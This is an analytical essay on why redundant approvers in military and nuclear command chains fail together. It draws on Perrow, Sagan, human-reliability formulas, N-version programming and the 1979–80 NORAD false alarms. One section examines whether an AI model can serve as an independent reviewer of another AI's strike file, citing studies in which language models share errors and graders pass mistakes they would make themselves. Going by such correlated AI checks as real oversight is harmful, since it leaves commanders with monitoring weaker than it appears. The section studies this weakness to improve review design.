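In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, describes a tension between two kinds of nuclear risk, deliberate use (Type A) and accidents (Type B). He discusses "de-alerting", which means building in hours or days of delay before anyone can launch. Supporters want it because it would reduce the danger from false alarms, while opponents fear that it would weaken deterrence and so make a deliberate attack more likely. A veto involves the same trade-off, since it lowers the chance of a mistaken launch but raises the chance that a valid order fails.

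The strength of the argument depends on β. A planner who thinks that one presidential order in a thousand would be bad, and that a failure of deterrence would be as terrible as a mistaken launch, should not want any of the example's officers to hold a veto. Under these assumptions, even the two-of-three rule is too strict. A critic can answer that the two harms are not equal. Once enemy missiles are in the air, a refusal to retaliate does not cause the attack. Deterrence is damaged earlier, when an enemy believes that refusals are likely. A veto limited to first use, when nobody has attacked yet, would therefore weaken deterrence much less than a veto over retaliation.

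The argument is much weaker for most conventional strikes. A commander who loses a target to a mistaken refusal can often propose it again the next day with better evidence. Some targets move, and troops under fire may need help within minutes, so a mistaken refusal can still lead to deaths. But it matters much less whether the enemy believes every order will be carried out.

Ford proposes to resolve the nuclear deadlock by giving leaders more time. He favours missile defences, and warning and communications systems that could survive an attack, so that a president could wait for proof before responding. He thinks this would reduce the risk of accidents without much loss of deterrence, though a rival that sees missile defences as a threat to its own deterrent may not agree. His approach is attractive for approval chains generally because it aims to improve people's judgement instead of changing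 how many must agree. If more time and better information let each officer in the example refuse 80% of bad actions instead of 60%, while still refusing 5% of good ones, the two-of-three rule would stop 89.6% of bad actions, close to what three vetoes achieved before, and false stops would stay at 0.7%. One officer's refusal of a bad action would then hold 96% of the time.

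## When several approvers rely on the same faulty information

Each of the three officers in the example misses 40% of bad actions. The figure of 6.4% for all three together comes from multiplying 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, which is correct only if the officers err independently. For two officers, the general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

Suppose the second of two approvers has an error rate of 0.4. If the two err independently, the chance that the second errs when the first does is also 0.4. But if both rely on the same report, and it wrongly describes a clinic as an ammunition store, that chance is close to 1. Multiplying their separate error rates would then make the approval chain seem safer than it is.

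According to a NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, no amount of redundancy can bring the total chance of failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. To see this limit in the example, suppose that 10% of bad actions come with a false report that no officer can detect, and that each officer independently misses a third of the rest. Each officer still misses 40% overall (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4). But three officers together now miss 13.3%, about twice the earlier figure, and ten miss 10%, compared with 0.01% if all their errors were independent. If all ten must approve, they also block 40% of good actions. After the first few officers, adding more blocks more good actions but gives almost no extra protection.

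*Redundancy Killers* (1998), an engineering paper, distinguishes two ways failures can be linked. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a second officer approves because the first did. Alternatively, a common external cause can produce both failures, as when one misleading image deceives two officers who never speak. Hiding the first officer's decision from the second would prevent the cascade, but the same image could still deceive both.

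### When a safety device causes the accident

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation of why designers fail to see such links in advance. He described hazardous systems by two properties. A system is *interactively complex* when its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. It is *tightly coupled* when each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to pause, improvise or substitute. Complexity lets small faults combine unexpectedly, and tight coupling lets the resulting problem spread before anyone understands it. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will occasionally have accidents however carefully people run them. He also distrusted redundancy as a cure, since every backup is another part that can interact with the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental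 Model of Redundancy (with examples)* mentions the near-meltdown at the Fermi reactor, where a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

The chain for answering a missile attack is tightly coupled because it has to finish within a missile's flight time. Hayes's seminar slides, *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2018), describe a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile launch from Cuba. A software test was simulating such a launch just as a real satellite came into view, and the operators mistook the combination for an attack. The other radars that should have contradicted the report were not working, and nobody had told the crew to expect a satellite. The alarm ended when the predicted explosion in Florida did not happen.

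Perrow's critics can point out that the chain recovered that day, and on every other day of the Cold War. Hayes sets out two readings of the American record. In one, redundant sensors, training and a strong safety culture kept the system safe, and near misses still left time to recover. In the other, hidden software faults, secrecy and hurried decisions made the system an accident waiting to happen. Near misses are consistent with both readings, so the record cannot show which is right. Perrow's theory is more useful for deciding where to look for links than for predicting how often they will cause harm.

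Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, examined warning sensors in a 1987 study that Hayes summarises. Carter thought it very unlikely that separate sensors would give the same false alarm at the same time, unless they could fail in the same way. He worried more about sensors disagreeing, which he considered normal. Adding too many sensors could produce more conflicting reports and complicate the software that reconciles them, which all the sensors depend on.

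Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, turned Perrow's doubts into a specific argument about adding people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In his 2004 paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that more guards might make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons. An added component can introduce a hidden common-cause failure. People may shirk when they expect others to do the work. They may also take greater risks when they feel better protected, which Sagan called overcompensation.

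Sagan explained the danger of a hidden common cause with aircraft engines. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying when the first stops, but any engine can also explode or catch fire and destroy the rest. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine fails with probability p, and there are n engines, the chance of losing all power is

1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ + (0.6p)ⁿ.

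The first part, 1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ, is the chance that at least one engine fails destructively. The second is the chance that every engine merely stops. The table uses p = 10%, far higher than for any real engine, to make the pattern easy to see.

| Engines | At least one destructive failure | Every engine merely stops | All power lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 8.2% |
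| 3 | 11.5% | 0.02% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 0.001% | 15.1% |

Two engines are safer than one, but three are more dangerous than one. Reliable engines follow the same order, with two carrying about 0.8 times the risk of one and three about 1.2 times. In extracts reprinted by Farnam Street, Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

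The comparison to the third engine fits a reviewer whose output everyone else in the approval chain relies on. A program that filters and labels the intelligence before any officer sees it may correct many small errors, but one fault in it can mislead every officer in the chain. Most added reviewers are different, because a reviewer who misses a bad action does not stop the others from catching it.

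Sagan's example of overcompensation is the Challenger launch. Each booster joint had two O-rings, so that the second would seal if the first leaked. All four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first wanted to postpone the launch, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold weakened both rings, so the backup had the same weakness that worried the managers. Vaughan's explanation is that managers were following NASA's established rules for acceptable risk. Sagan objects that the rules do not explain why nobody demanded more time. The two explanations are compatible, since people can follow a rule and also feel reassured by a backup. In an approval chain, the equivalent would be a command that strikes more often because it has added another review.

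Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three hypotheses in a computer simulation of a simple security system. Common-cause failure made the system less secure as guards were added. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-cause problem worse, while overcompensation did not produce this effect. A simulation can show only that an argument is coherent, but this one supports treating common-cause failure as the most serious of the three.

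### When more guards do help

Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan's paper in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Bunn agreed that guards are not like spare machine parts, and added that a site that expands quickly may overwork its guards, cut their training or check their backgrounds less carefully. But Bunn argued that Sagan had shown only that extra guards *can* be harmful, and that larger numbers sometimes make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, whereas a force large enough to win might stand and fight.

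Bunn also thought that a larger guard force could help against a traitor. A very small force may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule to its critical tasks. If one of five guards changes sides when they face three attackers, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor should matter much less in a force of twenty.

The dispute depends heavily on invented numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn changed only the form of the loss, so that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there. Bunn said nobody had published data showing which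 curve was right, and proposed collecting it from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged.

Bunn is more convincing about shirking, because it is hard to believe that a guard force becomes useless at six people. But these curves still combine the guards' chances of failure as if they were independent. They answer the objection about a common cause only in the case of the traitor, who harms a large force less because the other guards can fight without him. Twenty reviewers who read the same false report do not have this advantage, because the report can mislead all of them.

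### Formulas for linked human checkers

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents need a number for how much one person's error raises the chance of another's. They usually take it from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983. The 1980 draft, available from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains the reasoning behind the number.

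One of its examples is a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If the chance of setting each instrument wrongly were 1 in 100, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But a mistake in setting up the test equipment would make all three wrong. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of that mistake at 1 in 100. They judged that nine technicians in ten would become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting. The tenth would carry on, so all three instruments would be wrong one time in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often as if the errors were independent.

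For ordinary use, the handbook has five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the probability that a checker misses an error the previous checker also missed, based on N, the probability that a checker working alone would miss it. The table applies these formulas to three officers who must all approve an action, with N = 0.4 for bad actions. The last column uses the handbook's matching formulas for success, assuming each officer correctly approves 95% of good actions.

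| Dependence | Next checker also misses | With N = 0.4 | All three miss | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.400 | 0.064 | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.430 | 0.074 | 92.6% | 13.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.486 | 0.094 | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.700 | 0.196 | 80.4% | 9.7% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 60.0% | 5.0% |

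At high dependence, for instance, the first officer misses 40% of bad actions. The second misses (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70% of those, and the third misses 70% of the remainder. Together, the three officers miss 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6% of bad actions and stop 80.4%. Two independent officers would stop 84%, so making the first two officers independent stops more bad actions than adding a third linked officer.

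Dependence also reduces false stops, because officers who make the same mistakes tend to get the same cases right. At complete dependence, the three behave like one officer. Each still has a veto, but none will see a reason to refuse that the others missed.

Low and moderate dependence do surprisingly little damage in this table, so the choice of level matters a good deal. *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA* (Whaley, Boring and colleagues, 2007) reproduces a table that analysts use to choose the level. It gives complete dependence when the same crew performs both tasks, close together in time, in the same place and without new information. Officers who approve a strike one after another in the same operations room, from the same file, nearly fit this description. Whaley and colleagues warn against applying the table mechanically, since two different crews can repeat an error years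 apart if they share a mindset. They also say that a second checker who shares the operator's mindset is not truly independent.

The formulas have the general form a + (1 − a)N, where a, the degree of dependence, is 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that Swain and Guttmann chose these values without any documented basis and recommended revising them, but that engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades.

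Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure the level of dependence, *a*, among students operating a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's value for moderate dependence. This is weak evidence that the handbook is too optimistic, because each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the eight include only pairs that failed together at least once. The study also measured successive actions by one person, where dependence is probably stronger than between two people.

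The handbook's formulas can also understate the risk in long chains because they make each checker depend only on the one immediately before. Adding checkers therefore always helps unless dependence is complete. At high dependence, ten officers would miss only 1.6% of bad actions. But if 10% of bad actions come with a false report that no officer can detect, ten officers will miss at least 10%. The formulas suit a series of people who influence one another better than a group that relies on one bad source.

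### Twenty-seven programs and one launch decision

One way to try to avoid dependence is to have people work separately. Software engineers tried this with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program independently and the majority result is used. Airbus had already used paired programs on its A310 when Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether such programs fail independently.

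The task came from an aerospace company and resembled an early stage of a military approval chain. Each program used simulated radar reflections to determine whether to signal the launch of an interceptor against a missile. Students wrote 27 versions from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already passed several million tests.

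Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. The difference is roughly 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

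The students at the two universities had made some of the same mistakes. Four programmers assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

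Most of the programmers were students with little professional experience, but the most experienced one also made mistakes that others shared. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one. They rejected the calculation that multiplies the versions' failure rates. For approval chains, their experiment shows that physically separating people and forbidding them to talk removes only some of the links between them.

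### Whether a second AI model is an independent check

A staff that uses AI to prepare a strike file may want another AI to review it. Several research groups have measured whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 of these models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, which many more models had answered, the figures were 42% and 13%.

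Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models weaker than itself. An AI reviewer would likewise mark a faulty strike file as correct if it shared the mistake that produced the file.

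*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that failed on the same legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often overruled correct minority answers, as von Neumann's majority organ does when the minority signal is the true one.

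*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, the average of the three forecasts is worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. For human forecasters the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the human figures come from other research and any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when an unlikely event happens.

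*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) helps explain the pattern. Its experiment gave 20 prompts to eight AI classifiers, 100 times each. On any one prompt, the classifiers' answers varied independently. Across prompts, the correlations between their answers reached 0.69, because a prompt that was hard for one was usually hard for the others. Knight and Leveson suspected that their programmers also found the same problems hard. Asking several models repeatedly would average out the random variation without making a hard case easier.

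Some evidence favours mixing models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. A military staff should not dismiss a gain that large. The paper nonetheless treats the fact that models come from different companies as weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. It recommends measuring the correlation between the models' failures, and doing so again after every update. It also warns that a mixed group of models cannot correct a fault in the specification they all receive.

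Agreement between two models is a poor measure of their independence, since two good models will agree whenever both are right. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) instead examines shared errors, especially identical wrong answers to easy questions. Its method gives less weight to a reviewer whose errors resemble those of the model under review. A military version would need many past cases in which the truth is known, and there may be few for strikes on remote targets.

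Giving an AI reviewer a fresh start makes it less dependent on the AI whose work it checks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists four kinds of independence between the two: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, has no memory of earlier reviews, does not defer to the writer, and is a different model. A strike-review system could meet all four conditions and still check the file against the same outdated record that the first AI used.

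An AI reviewer in a chain that already depends on AI should therefore count as a linked check until measurements show otherwise. The handbook's formulas give a rough estimate of how much dependence weakens a check, although Swain and Guttmann wrote them for people. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses only 10% of bad actions. It would catch 90% of those the first system wrongly passed if the two were independent, but only 45% at high dependence. Even the lower rate may be useful, particularly for slips such as swapped coordinates. Better models also make fewer errors in total, so joint errors can become rarer even as the remaining errors become more alike. None of these experiments involved targeting, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

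### Four things that approvers can share

Two approvers may rely on the same sensor, database, model or assumption. To find the source of an error, an investigator can trace the information from the target to the approvers. If the raw reading was wrong, the sensor was at fault. If the reading was right but the stored description of the site was wrong, the database was at fault. If both were right but the software produced the wrong conclusion, the model was at fault. If the software's output was also right but the approvers misunderstood it, the fault was in an assumption they shared.

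| Shared by the approvers | Example of a common failure | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A faulty detector reports heat that is not there | A sensor that works on another physical principle and reports by its own route |
| Database | Every file lists a building under its former use | A new observation of the site, or a record that others compile from their own sources |
| Model | One program labels a truck as a missile launcher in a clear image | A person or program that examines the raw image by another method |
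| Assumption | Everyone takes people gathering at night for fighters | Someone with different knowledge who looks for an innocent explanation |

A remedy for one source of faulty information may do nothing for the others. A second sensor does not help if false information enters the system after the sensors, as it did when test data appeared on American warning screens in 1979. A sharper image does not correct a database that lists the wrong use for a building, the kind of error at issue in the Minab school strike of 2026, because the image will confirm that the building is at the listed location. A different AI model can help with a misread image, but it will repeat the database's error if it uses the database without checking it.

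Swain and Guttmann's draft illustrates the difference with a tax return. A firm that prepares a return from a customer's false but believable records depends on them completely, and careful arithmetic does not reduce that dependence. If the customer does the sums alone and then checks them the same way, dependence is high. Adding the columns upwards instead of downwards lowers it, and repeating the work from scratch a day later makes the arithmetic essentially independent. But the delay will not help much if the customer has misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, because they are likely to misread it again.

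Shared assumptions are the hardest to remove because people seldom write them down, whereas a staff can list its sensors, databases and models. Separating reviewers by rank or office does little if they have the same training and briefing. A reviewer who knows the district, or who has orders to find evidence that the target is civilian, is more likely to notice the mistake, provided that this reviewer can see information beyond the file the others have approved.

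## What stopped the missile-warning false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Between 1979 and 1983, duty officers in the United States and the Soviet Union several times saw signs on their screens of a nuclear attack that was not happening. Each alarm ended before anyone launched a weapon. The American alarms are much easier to reconstruct because officials timed them almost to the minute and the government has since released many of their memos.

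Four American command posts watched for an attack. NORAD gathered data from every warning satellite and radar and sent its analysis to the other three: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in their inquiry, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that the satellites and the newer radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

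### The ladder of warning conferences

When the data looked suspicious, the four posts held a telephone conference, which could move up through three levels. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences at each level from January 1979 through June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | What it was for | Times held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Deciding whether the data showed a threat | 3,703 routine; 147 for possible threats |
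| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judging the threat and starting steps to help forces survive | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Deciding how to respond | 0 |

The bottom level was busy because a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch also detects other sources of heat. Duty officers averaged nearly seven routine conferences a day, and about two a week on possible threats to North America. The number of routine conferences rose from 1,544 in all of 1979 to 2,159 in the first half of 1980.

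Four alarms reached the second level. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. On 9 November test data entered the live system. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) by William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser. A bad computer chip caused the fourth alarm, on 3 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), adds an alarm on 6 June, and The Harvard Crimson's *How likely is accidental nuclear war* also counts five. The higher count is probably a mistake, because Odom wrote on 6 June, in the White House's *Another False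 Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that that day's alarm had stayed below the second level.

SAC did not have to wait for any of these conferences. Its duty controller could order bomber crews to their aircraft based on a single display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter that some armed bombers were always in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 they sat on the ground, where missiles could destroy them. Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts* that the bombers' alert status therefore had to rise on any warning, however unlikely. As in the three-officer example, precautions followed the any-one rule, since any one post could trigger them. Retaliation required the president, and none of these alarms reached him through the conference system.

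### Test data in the live system, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. A later posting by the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the 1979 false alarm occurred when NORAD was testing its new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the regular warning display. It calls the popular account a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives that account, in which a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a US military base, says the testers were supposed to use an offline backup but ran the scenario on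 the operational system. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Once the scenario was in the live system, NORAD's computers automatically passed the warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. This produced a common-cause failure, with every centre receiving the same false warning at once. An officer who rang another post to ask whether it also saw missiles would have heard that it did, but this would not have confirmed the attack, because both screens depended on one source.

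Officers recognized the 1979 alarm as false by checking it against direct sensor data. Brown described the check in a memo for Carter, which Odom (1979) passed to the national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the data did not match the alarm. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, and both systems were working normally. The Pentagon had meanwhile called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. The difference may be the time between the conference's conclusion and NORAD's formal statement.

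By then, ten fighters had taken off to intercept an attack. The president's emergency command aircraft, a converted Boeing 747, had also taken off, without the president or the defence secretary aboard. Brown conceded that both launches needed clearer procedures.

Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted as well. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and The Harvard Crimson reports that the crews of about 1,000 missile silos were alerted. Brown had better information and wrote within two weeks, but he also had a reason to be reassuring, since his memo ends with points to stress if Congress or the press asked questions. Crews may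 have received a warning without a formal change of alert, which would make both versions roughly true. Smith also claims that command centres notified the president, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's statement that a missile attack conference proved unnecessary.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that top American leaders had not heard about the warning at the time. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything before newspapers reported the alert.

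Test data got through twice more in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a computer matching a simulated missile to a real track on 5 March, and an operator in Australia setting a switch wrongly on 6 March, which sent test data out as real. No forces moved either time. For the second test, NORAD had warned all participants 72 hours ahead, kept them on an open voice line and put a general in the room, so everyone recognised the error at once. The previous November, it had taken sensor checks and a conference to establish that the data came from a test.

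### A failed chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed in the device that prepared these messages and began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles. Which digits changed and which command posts received the altered messages were both random. This fault does not explain every false reading, since one post briefly showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and another showed six on 6 June.

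The alarm of 28 May lasted six seconds at SAC, and nobody acted on it. The one on 3 June began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time and lasted half an hour. The times below come mainly from Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), and Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

| Minutes from first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
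| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
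| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's own screens showed no attack at any point, because they received their data by another route. This helped NORAD's staff dismiss the alarm, but it also meant they could not see what they were sending to others. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that the staff had wrongly assumed everyone else saw what they saw.

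Hart and Goldwater list three things that persuaded the command posts that the alarm was false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the posts' displays did not match. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had already landed. The mismatch was good evidence of a fault, which the posts did not have in November, when they had all agreed on a false warning.

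Brown wrote that the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes. This probably explains why Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each alarm had lasted about three minutes. Ending the alert took ten times as long. At minute 24, the Pentagon's duty officer moved the conference up a level, although NORAD had already called the data false. Hart and Goldwater say this was a way to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. That reading is generous, but even if it is right, the only way the duty officer found to cancel an alarm also involved telling forces to prepare for an attack.

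### The aircraft that took off anyway

A threat assessment conference automatically set off certain protective steps, including getting command aircraft off the ground. Pacific Command's aircraft, Blue Eagle, prepared to leave as soon as the conference began. According to Hart and Goldwater, it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. It stayed up for several hours.

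Budura's times seem to contradict this, since they put the launch at minute 26 and NORAD's formal "no" at minute 29. But the crew needed seven minutes to get airborne. If the order went out at minute 26, the aircraft took off at about minute 33. If the crew started when the conference did, it took off at about minute 31. Both times are later than the formal "no", and much later than NORAD's first report that the sensors were clear. In a summary attached to *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980), the Pentagon told Congress only that one such aircraft in the Pacific had taken off.

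The president's command aircraft near Washington had been about to do the same. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, it had already taxied into position when the missiles disappeared from the Pentagon's display and the senior watch officer told it to hold. So one crew received a stop order and the other did not, or received it too late. NORAD's finding that there was no attack did not by itself cancel anything the alarm had started. Somebody had to send a separate order to each unit already moving, and any unit that nobody thought of or could reach in time carried on. On 3 June this only wasted some fuel, but for the same reason, an operator's correct and timely refusal could fail to halt a strike.

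### The same fault three days later

After 3 June NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration, partly to try to reproduce the error. Engineers had also installed software to catch it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back and the software failed to detect it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the reserve centre's showed 2,020.

SAC sounded the alarm within two minutes, and its crews again started their engines. This time the Pentagon held only a missile display conference. NORAD gave its "no" about a minute and a half later, and the conference ended four minutes after the first false display. The president's aircraft did not move, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes, until the false numbers had stopped. Everybody involved knew by then that the system could display missiles that did not exist, but under SAC's procedure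 the controller had no reason to treat the display differently than on 3 June.

Hart and Goldwater defend these alerts as prudent because starting an engine is very different from launching an attack, and bombers may have only minutes to escape. Their defense seems fair for 3 June but is harder to accept for 6 June, when the warning had almost no value as evidence.

### Which alarm woke Brzezinski

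Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before ringing the president, and told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom rang back to say there were 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski planned to wake Carter, Odom rang a third time and said that other warning systems had detected nothing. Brzezinski told the story to Robert Gates, later defence secretary, who recounted it in his memoirs.

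In 2012 the National Security Archive dated this call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, fits November. Most of the other details fit June better. The June alarm started shortly before 3 a.m. and lasted long enough for three telephone calls, whereas the November conference ended in under six minutes. The numbers in Gates's story also resemble the jump from 200 to 2,020 on SAC's screen. In a note the Archive released later, Odom says he monitored the June conference and found it "eerie".

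Memories of Brzezinski's call may also include details from a third alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke Odom on 3 October 1979 to report a missile off the Oregon coast, and how he wondered what to do with the four or five minutes left. June 1980 is the most likely date for Brzezinski's call, but it isn't certain.

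Whatever its date, the call shows a false alarm moving outside the formal escalation process. No missile attack conference had met, yet Carter was perhaps a minute from hearing about 2,200 missiles from his adviser Brzezinski, who already believed that the United States had to hit back. Brzezinski held off because he himself insisted on confirmation.

### What the military repaired

NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing before November 1979, and had been told there was no money. Afterwards it got a separate test centre at a cost of $16 million. GAO records three further repairs after the June alarms:

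- New programs traced each message through its preparation, to make sure that what went out matched what had come in.
- A new display let NORAD see what it was sending to the other posts, and its commander now had to release every outgoing warning.
- The message that checked the lines no longer looked like an attack warning with the numbers left at zero.

The old line-check message is a good example of the safety devices Perrow distrusted. Engineers had added it to make the system more dependable, but it allowed a fault in a cheap chip to produce a false warning of attack.

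Brown thought that the June alarms were caused by the faulty circuit, weak error checks in the software, and NORAD's inability to see its own output. Fixing any one of these beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alarms. In August, Brown admitted that the simple error checks then in place would probably miss the same failure again, so NORAD kept using its backup computer while engineers installed a stronger check. The system contained 552 similar circuit boards. Nobody had been able to make the suspect chip fail again in tests, which surprised Carter, who wrote an exclamation mark in the margin.

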